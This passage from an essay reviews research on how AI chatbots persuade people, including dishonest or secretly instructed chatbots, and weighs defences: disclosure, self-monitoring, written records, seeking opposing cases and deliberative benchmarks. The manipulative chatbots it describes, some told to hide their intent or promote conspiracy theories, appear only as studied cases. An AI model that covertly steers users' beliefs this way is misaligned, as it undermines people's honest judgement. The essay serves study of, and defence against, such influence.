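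After the tutorial, the share of people persuaded was lower in all three conversations, including the one about the charity, and not only with the dishonest chatbot. Those who did agree to pay showed hints of better judgement. They offered more to the charity than people who had watched the video ($71.81 against $62.45) and less to the chatbot with no good cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But these averages come from small groups and leave out everyone who refused.

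Older research on misinformation is more encouraging. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a review of 33 experiments on inoculation, with 37,075 participants in total. Inoculation means showing people weakened examples of misleading techniques before they meet the real thing. It improved participants' ability to tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. In another set of five studies, inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify the technique, but it helped them judge what was true only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy. Most of this work tested posts and headlines rather than conversations.

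*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that conversations in which an AI corrected false claims reduced people's belief in misinformation but did not leave them better at judging claims for themselves.

### The cost of resisting accurate arguments

In most of these experiments, the chatbot was either dishonest or arguing about a question with no agreed answer. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested the effect of suspicion when the chatbot has the better case. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one of these beliefs with GPT-4.1, which had instructions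 to argue for the economists' view and not to make up evidence.

Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. A stronger version added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a photograph of him beside a politician from that party. Others read an even-handed message that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to prevent it, and the rest read no message.

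Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who received no message. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder partisan message and by 0.86 after the stronger one, which reduced persuasion by 28%. The stronger message also lowered the share of people who abandoned the belief completely from 34.4% to 22.1%. The even-handed message had no detectable effect.

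Republicans read that the model leaned left, and Democrats read that the same model leaned right. The messages raised suspicion in both groups and weakened persuasion, with no clear difference between the groups in how much. Since the model can't have leaned against both parties overall, people were responding more to what they had read about the chatbot than to any bias they had found in its arguments. People who read the stronger message wrote more and argued more instead of dismissing the chatbot, and on average this effort helped them keep a mistaken belief.

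They also rated the chatbot as less persuasive, so as a group they had some idea that it had moved them less. But knowing they had resisted an argument would not help them if the argument was sound. The messages also reduced people's trust in AI and their willingness to let it challenge their opinions again. Orchinik and Rand's warning did not detectably reduce trust in AI, perhaps because it described what people can instruct a model to do rather than which side the model favors.

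That warning might still make people resist good arguments, since every model in those experiments was trying to persuade rather than simply inform. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories moved people about as far as chatbots that debunked them. If a warning halved both effects, it would prevent about as much good as harm for someone who used both kinds of chatbot equally often. By contrast, instructing the chatbot to use only accurate arguments mainly weakened the effect of promoting conspiracy theories.

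DiGiuseppe and Robison could describe the lost persuasion as a drawback because they could compare it with the consensus of economists. Even so, one of their six statements, that the government should cut spending when money is short, as a household must, is partly a judgement about what governments ought to do. There is no such consensus on Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's 60 policies. Revealing the chatbot's instructions halved its influence on people's opinions of those policies, so nobody can say how much of the lost influence would have improved those opinions.

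## Whether self-monitoring could work as a defence

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people resisted a chatbot much better after reading its actual instructions, but ordinary users seldom see such instructions. The woman who moved from 40 to 55 on assisted dying would have to notice any unwanted influence unaided, and then remove it, to protect herself by monitoring her own mind.

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke analysed this problem in *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994). By mental contamination they mean that a person ends up with a judgement, emotion or behaviour she does not want, because of mental processes that she is unaware of or cannot control. To correct it, she has to meet four conditions:

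1. She is aware of the influence.
2. She is motivated to correct it.
3. She knows which way it pushed her, and how far.
4. She is able to adjust her judgement by that much.

Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, give nearly the same list. They add that wanting to be accurate is not enough, because people can think hard about an argument without asking what might be biasing them.

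### The four conditions in a conversation with AI

People often fail at the first condition. *Causal Uncertainty and Correction of Judgments*, citing Wilson and Brekke, notes that there are often few reliable signs of bias in the situation or in one's own mind. *Sources of Mental Contamination* (2000) proposes that people detect bias by working out where a thought came from, and that contamination is more likely when its source resembles the one they mean to rely on. The woman means to rely on her own reasoning, and an argument she has since put into her own words resembles that much more than an advertising slogan does.

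Even people who have read about an influence may not remember it. Of the 497 participants who saw the chatbot's instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 79.1% correctly recalled the disclosure afterwards.

People have little motivation to correct a change of opinion that they welcome. Someone who believes she simply learned something sees nothing to correct. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* makes a related argument that people who think a prejudice is justified may act on it more strongly instead of restraining it.

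Someone who wants to correct for a chatbot's influence on her beliefs can usually work out its direction more easily than its size, since she probably remembers which side the chatbot took. To know the size, she would need to know how much her own belief actually changed, which nobody can observe. She could subtract the average change found in research, but her own change may have been much larger or smaller. She would also want to remove only the part of the influence that did not come from good reasons.

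Knowing about an influence can change what people think of the persuader without changing their opinion back. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) tested a chatbot that secretly adapted to people's physiological signals. Once participants learned this, they rated the chatbot less persuasive, but the effect on their attitudes was less clear. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so the order of the conversations could also explain the lower ratings. Salvi and colleagues' study of book shoppers provides better evidence. Even after learning which books the chatbot had promoted, most people who had wanted to keep their book still wanted to.

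### Correcting too much

People who try to correct themselves can overshoot. Wilson and Brekke, quoted in Econlib (2010), survey experiments in which researchers drew people's attention to a possible bias. The bias disappeared in some experiments, but in others people corrected too little, too much or not at all.

Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993), in *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, had 83 students classify tones as high or low and write down the words they heard with them. A few of the words meant "helpful" for some students and "dishonourable" for others. The students then heard about Thomas, a research assistant who gave exam questions to a friend afraid of failing. Students who had written down the positive words liked Thomas more (6.10 out of 9) than those with the negative words (4.95).

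Before the story, half the students answered questions that reminded them of the first task. For them the effect reversed, to 5.60 after the positive words and 6.95 after the negative ones. Strack and colleagues suggest that these students moved their answers away from the presumed influence and went too far. The researchers had not predicted this reversal, and it did not appear when students described Thomas in their own words. Each group had only about 20 people, and researchers have since had trouble reproducing the results of some classic experiments of this kind.

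Petty and colleagues found that people over-corrected when responding to an argument. Students at Ohio State University read a speech in favour of compulsory final exams. The speaker, who used to work at the rival University of Michigan, had either praised or insulted Ohio State's students. The researchers asked half the readers not to let their feelings about the speaker affect their opinion of the exams before they gave it.

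In the second of two experiments, with 56 students, this request raised support for the exams from 7.21 to 11.64 among those who read the insulting speaker, on a scale from −16 to 16. Among those who read the pleasant speaker, support went from 10.57 to 9.29, a difference that chance could explain. With the request, the insulting speaker was more persuasive than the pleasant one.

Some of these students believed the exams might start the next year, so they had good reason to think carefully. Without the request, they supported the exams about equally whoever the speaker was (9.00 and 8.43). When given the request, they still corrected for a bias that hardly existed. Each condition had only about seven students, but the first experiment, with 120 students, also produced a slight reversal.

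A user who fears that she is prejudiced against machines could give a chatbot's argument too much weight. Another user, convinced that every chatbot manipulates people, might lower her confidence from 55 to 30 even though some of what she heard was true and relevant.

Partway through the second experiment, Michigan's football team beat Ohio State's. Students who took part after the defeat said they had made little effort to set aside their feelings about the speaker, whether or not the researchers had asked them to. The request also had no effect on their opinions. Petty and colleagues suggest that people may not correct for strong feelings they consider justified.

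People also often correct too little. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, hearing some information repeatedly biased people's judgements. A warning that the repetitions came from speakers with vested interests reduced the average bias score from 28.3 to about 8.8 (calculated from the published averages) but did not eliminate the bias.

In all these experiments, people could in principle ignore the biasing factor, because a list of words or an insult has nothing to do with Thomas or exams. A chatbot's argument is harder to correct for, since the same sentences may contain both a good reason and a misleading selection of facts.

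### Felt influence as an alarm

People who can't correct an influence precisely might still use the feeling of being steered as a warning. How far they should trust it depends on how often people notice manipulation, how common manipulation is, and how often people suspect it wrongly. In the shopping experiment, about 22% of people who used the persuading chatbot reported any bias. This example also assumes that 5% of conversations are manipulative and that people wrongly suspect 10% of the rest.

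Out of 1,000 conversations:

- 50 are manipulative. People notice 11 of these (22%) and miss 39.
- 950 are not. People wrongly suspect 95 of these (10%).

Of her 106 alarms (11 + 95), 11 are right, or about one in ten, and she misses 78% of the manipulation. The absence of an alarm is hardly reassuring either, because 39 of the 894 conversations that raise no suspicion are manipulative. That is 4.4%, barely below the 5% she could have assumed without considering her feelings at all.

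The table shows the share of alarms that are right under other assumptions.

| Share of conversations that are manipulative | 2% false alarms | 10% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 73% | 35% | 22% |
| 50% | 92% | 69% | 52% |

The 78% stays the same throughout because it depends only on how often people notice manipulation. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to conceal its intent, 14.6% of people reported bias. At that rate, people would miss about 85% of manipulation.

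The assumption of 10% false alarms is at least plausible. In the shopping experiment, roughly that share reported bias after using the neutral chatbot, although that chatbot did place sponsored books first. The 5% is a guess. The right figure must vary widely between settings, and should be much higher for a shop's own assistant than for a chatbot helping with homework. An alarm is therefore more trustworthy where someone has an obvious motive to manipulate, but recognising that motive takes knowledge of the situation rather than introspection.

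These figures also assume that people react to a sense of being steered. Someone who treats any felt change of view as an alarm will have far more false alarms. In the study by Hewitt and colleagues, 44% of people said a chatbot had changed their views, though nobody had instructed it to persuade them. At that rate, the 950 ordinary conversations would produce 418 false alarms. Even if all 50 manipulative conversations also raised alarms, only 50 of the 468 alarms would be correct, again about one in ten.

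Whether such a poor alarm is useful depends on what people do when it goes off. If they reject whatever the chatbot told them, they lose the benefit of 95 ordinary conversations to avoid the harm of 11 manipulative ones. That is worthwhile only if a manipulative conversation does more than about nine times as much harm as an ordinary one does good. If they instead spend two minutes checking the chatbot's main claim, a false alarm wastes only those two minutes.

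### The argument against self-monitoring

The case against relying on self-monitoring rests on three premises:

1. People feel only a small part of the change in their views.
2. What they feel does not distinguish changes that came from good reasons from changes that came from bad ones.
3. The mind that judges the argument is the mind that the argument has already changed.

If all three are true, a person can watch her own mind conscientiously and still not know which arguments to resist.

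The evidence that people feel little of the change comes largely from errors of recall. For example, students who read about spanking remembered only about a quarter of how much their views had changed. The best reply is that catching 11 manipulative conversations out of 50 is better than catching none, provided that false alarms do little harm.

Partial detection can also help people collectively. Suppose 1,000 people use a manipulative chatbot and 1,000 use an honest one. At the rates in the example, about 220 of the first group would suspect something, compared with 100 of the second. No user could trust her own suspicion, but anyone who collected the reports could easily tell the chatbots apart. This would protect only later users, and someone would have to collect the reports.

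The claim that feelings don't separate good reasons from bad ones is harder to answer. Someone who accepts an invented fact feels that she has learned something, just as she would with a real one. Thinking about her own beliefs may not help either. In *Thinking about Believing* (O'Leary and Fletcher, 2024), 155 students rated whether scientists should be able to modify human DNA, then read a short passage arguing against their view. Half compared the passage with their beliefs and considered how convincing it was, while the others commented on things like its grammar. Both groups moved towards the passage's view. The students who reflected on their beliefs moved slightly more, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

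The experiment gives no evidence that reflection works as a defence. The extra change in belief, if real, may have come from sensible open-mindedness or from taking a weak argument seriously. One passage, for instance, asked readers to imagine the Nazis with gene-editing technology.

One reply is that people respond to the quality of evidence even if they can't feel the difference. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, large belief changes were more common when a chatbot debunked a conspiracy theory than when it promoted one. Another reply, probably the strongest, is that people can check whether a claim is true. But this partly concedes the case against self-monitoring, because people who check a claim are examining the world rather than their own minds.

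The worry about a changed mind judging itself is tied to an old assumption about belief, that people first understand a claim and then freely decide whether to accept it. Wilson and Brekke, quoted in Bet On It's *Bias, Assent, and the Psychological Plausibility of Rational Irrationality*, trace this assumption to Descartes. If it is right, people can safely listen to anything. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, whom Wilson and Brekke cite, argued instead that people begin to believe a claim as they understand it and need further effort to reject it. On his view, the woman who stops to evaluate the chatbot's claim already partly believes it.

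Philosophers who study disagreement have a requirement that makes this worry more precise. David Christensen says that a reason for discounting someone's opinion must be independent of the reasoning behind one's own. In his example, which *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) discusses, you hear two young musicians and think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, but he turns out to be Aksel's father. You may discount his opinion because fathers are seldom impartial, but not simply because you are sure that Kirsten was better, since that is what the two of you disagree about.

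The woman breaks this rule if she concludes that the chatbot argued well because legalising assisted dying now seems right to her. She also breaks it if she goes back to her 40 and rejects the argument because it conflicts with her old opinion, which is no more neutral than her new one. Ballantyne calls doing the same to other people "dogmatic dismissal" and points out that it would let anyone dismiss any opponent.

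The best reply is that a short conversation leaves her standards of evidence and her convictions about other moral questions intact. If the chatbot persuaded her that people should always be free to end their own suffering, she can ask whether she accepts this for a healthy 20-year-old after a painful break-up. If she doesn't, the principle needs revising, whatever she now feels about assisted dying.

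A user may also have independent reasons to discount a chatbot, such as learning who pays for it. Ballantyne notes that a juror can discount a lawyer's expert witnesses because the lawyer chose them, even if none of the experts is personally biased. A user can likewise discount a chatbot's accurate facts if it was instructed to select facts that favour one side.

This reply weakens as the AI shapes more of a person's thinking. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, chatbots changed people's general approach to moral dilemmas for at least two weeks. Someone who discusses moral questions with the same assistant every day may have fewer independent convictions left to test its arguments against.

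### Why moral questions give little feedback

Another reply to the whole argument is that self-monitoring might be a skill that people haven't yet had the chance to learn. Practice alone is probably not enough to teach it. In *Performance-related feedback as a strategy to overcome spontaneous occupational stereotypes*, participants repeatedly responded to pairings that contradicted stereotypes about jobs. They became faster with or without feedback, but more accurate only with it.

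That task had right answers, so the researchers could tell people when they were wrong. On assisted dying, the woman could check the chatbot's factual claims and, if the law changed, read about what happened. She would still have to decide how to weigh peaceful deaths that patients wanted against deaths that patients accepted under pressure from relatives. People who disagreed about the law beforehand could agree on every fact about its results and still disagree about whether it had been a mistake.

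She also has no independent way to judge whether the chatbot changed her values for the better. If she judges by her present values, she will tend to approve of the change, just as someone persuaded by a chatbot arguing the opposite side would tend to approve of theirs.

Training could get around part of this problem, because a trainer can know whether a chatbot had secret instructions to conceal evidence without knowing whether assisted dying is right. People could practise on conversations with chatbots, guess which ones had a hidden aim and then see the instructions. This feedback could teach them to recognise unfair methods on moral as well as factual questions, though not to judge whether their opinions had improved. In ordinary use they don't get even this feedback, because the instructions stay hidden after the conversation ends.

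### Aids that do not rely on introspection

A person can also get help from records, time, opposing arguments or other people. The table compares these aids.

| Aid | What it provides | How far researchers have tested it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing down one's view and confidence beforehand | An accurate record of the earlier view | Routine as a measurement, but the AI experiments did not test it as a defence |
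| Waiting before acting or deciding | Time for a temporary change to fade | Follow-up surveys show fading, but the delay was not a strategy that people chose |
| Asking for the opposing case | Facts and arguments the chatbot left out | Tested as a correction for false claims |
| Consulting another person | A judge whom the conversation has not changed | Tested in organised deliberation, but not as a remedy for AI persuasion |

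A written record saves people from having to remember their earlier opinion, but it doesn't prevent persuasion. In most of the AI experiments, participants rated their opinion shortly before the conversation, and their opinions still changed. The researchers didn't usually show them their old rating when asking for the new one, though. Doing so would have been a fairer test of written records.

The record would be more useful if it included reasons. Suppose the woman writes beforehand, "40, fairly sure, mainly because I worry about pressure on old people. Good evidence of effective safeguards would change my mind." If the chatbot then gives her such evidence and it checks out, she has changed her view by a standard she set before the conversation. If she shifts to 55 because of a moving story about one patient, she can see that the change did not meet that standard. Writing down her confidence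 matters too, because a chatbot that agrees with her may leave her on the same side but much surer.

Waiting would remove much of a typical effect, since more than half of GPT-4o's effect in the *Science* experiments on political persuasion had faded after a month. But people may forget a good argument as easily as a bad one. The effect of debunking conspiracy theories was still there after two months, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that well-supported changes may last longer. However, the two sets of experiments also differed in topic and participants, so the quality of the evidence may not explain the difference.

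The most direct remedy for a one-sided conversation is to ask for the opposing case. If a chatbot has mentioned four facts in favour of legalisation and none against, it may supply the missing ones if asked. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* presents counter-speech (arguing against a false claim) as an effective way to stop people believing the claim after its source has withdrawn it. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, a second chatbot's rebuttal more than reversed the first one's effect. In both cases, though, the researchers knew that the original claim was false and chose to correct it. A user has to think of asking, and a chatbot with a hidden aim could give her a deliberately weak version of the opposing case. She would do better to ask a different system or read an actual opponent.

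A friend who has not talked with the chatbot comes closest to the independent judge that Christensen's rule requires. She might also be good at estimating how far the chatbot has changed someone's views. In Douglas and Sutton's experiments, people judged fairly accurately how far a text had moved others but underestimated how far it had moved them. However, a friend has biases too, and she may have formed her opinion by talking with another chatbot. The six models that Hewitt and colleagues tested had very similar effects on people's views, so if two friends consulted different chatbots and agree, their opinions may not be independent checks on each other.

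### Deliberation as an outside standard

DeliberationBench, a test that Hewitt and colleagues developed, has outside researchers rather than users judge an AI's influence. People can't agree which way a chatbot ought to move opinion on contested questions, so scoring models by whether they move people in the right direction wouldn't work. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people can more easily agree on a fair process. They use deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s to find out what a representative group of citizens would think if they had time and good information.

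The researchers compared their results with four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, voting, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. In their experiment with 4,088 people, the average shifts after discussing these subjects with an AI tended to resemble the shifts in the polls. If there were no real relationship, results this strong would arise by chance about 2% of the time for the questions on American politics and about 1% of the time for those on AI policy. The control group, who talked about travel, showed no sign of a relationship.

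Participants' impressions of the models would have been a poor substitute for this comparison. Participants found DeepSeek-V3.1 accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and they rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most measures, but the models did not differ detectably in how they changed people's views.

The results only partly resembled those of the polls. Deliberation reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by an average of 0.31 points out of 10, while conversations with AI left it about the same (+0.03). Opinions also became slightly more spread out after people talked with an AI, though not clearly more so than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been telling people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

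The standard is open to question. Experts choose what goes into a poll's briefing materials, and no choice is entirely neutral. The approach comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data come from Americans. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. An AI might sometimes inform people better than the poll did, and a mismatch would then count against it unfairly. For this reason, Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls. They recommend investigating large mismatches one by one, especially if they benefit the company that made the model.

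A more basic limit for an individual user is that the benchmark compares averages. It could show that a model tends to push people in a direction that informed citizens don't take, but not whether one conversation was fair, since a chatbot could match the informed citizens' average by manipulating people. A good score for an ordinary model also wouldn't apply to the same model after a company had given it secret instructions.

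### A rule that needs no detection

A person who can't tell good arguments from bad ones on a subject could decide in advance not to be persuaded by either. Scott Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019, first published in 2013) defends a version of this rule. In psychology, learned helplessness means giving up after finding that one's efforts make no difference. In the essay, a friend complains that people lack the basic skill of believing arguments, because they don't accept a conclusion even when given a valid argument for it. Alexander agrees at first, then decides that teaching people this skill would be a terrible idea.

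Alexander thinks he could out-argue the average uneducated person on almost anything, even when arguing for a false claim. Such a person would be wise to ignore how convincing Alexander sounds. He was in the same position when he read Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric rewriting of ancient history. He found Velikovsky convincing, then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and concluded that his sense of being convinced was worthless on this subject.

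The reasoning follows from the standard rule for updating on evidence:

odds after hearing the argument = odds before × (chance of a convincing argument if the claim is true ÷ chance of one if it is false)

Suppose a woman thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true. If a chatbot can make a convincing case for 90% of true claims but only 30% of false ones, a convincing case multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 30 = 3 and should raise her confidence to 75%. If it can do so for 80% of false claims, a convincing case multiplies the odds by only 90 ÷ 80 = 1.125 and should raise her confidence to about 53%. As AI gets better at arguing for falsehoods, being convinced becomes weaker evidence that a claim is true, unless AI improves proportionally at arguing for truths.

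The rule has an advantage over self-monitoring. The woman responds the same way whatever the chatbot is doing, so she doesn't have to feel the influence, trace its cause or detect a hidden motive.

This also makes her reject good arguments. In the example with 1,000 conversations, ignoring them all would protect her from 50 manipulative ones but lose the benefit of the other 950. If each of those 950 would have improved her views a little, the rule is worthwhile only if a manipulative conversation does more than 19 times as much harm as an ordinary one does good. She could instead move only half as far as an argument seems to justify, which would turn her 55 into a 47.5. But that would halve both the benefits and the harms, so the ratio between them would stay the same.

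Alexander does not apply the rule to most subjects, where he still trusts his own reasoning. He is most wary of notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. In a note to the 2013 version, he suggests that he is probably describing the familiar idea of compartmentalisation, or keeping an idea apart from the rest of one's beliefs. A person who follows him has to decide where to apply the rule, and she may misjudge how well she understands a subject.

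On factual questions she can rely on experts, as Alexander did with ancient history. Moral questions have no comparable authority, so the rule mostly preserves her existing beliefs, including any that an earlier chatbot persuaded her of. If she shares a mistaken belief with most people around her, the rule preserves that too. Someone in 1750 who refused on principle to be moved by clever moral arguments would have rejected many bad ones, but he would also have gone on accepting slavery.
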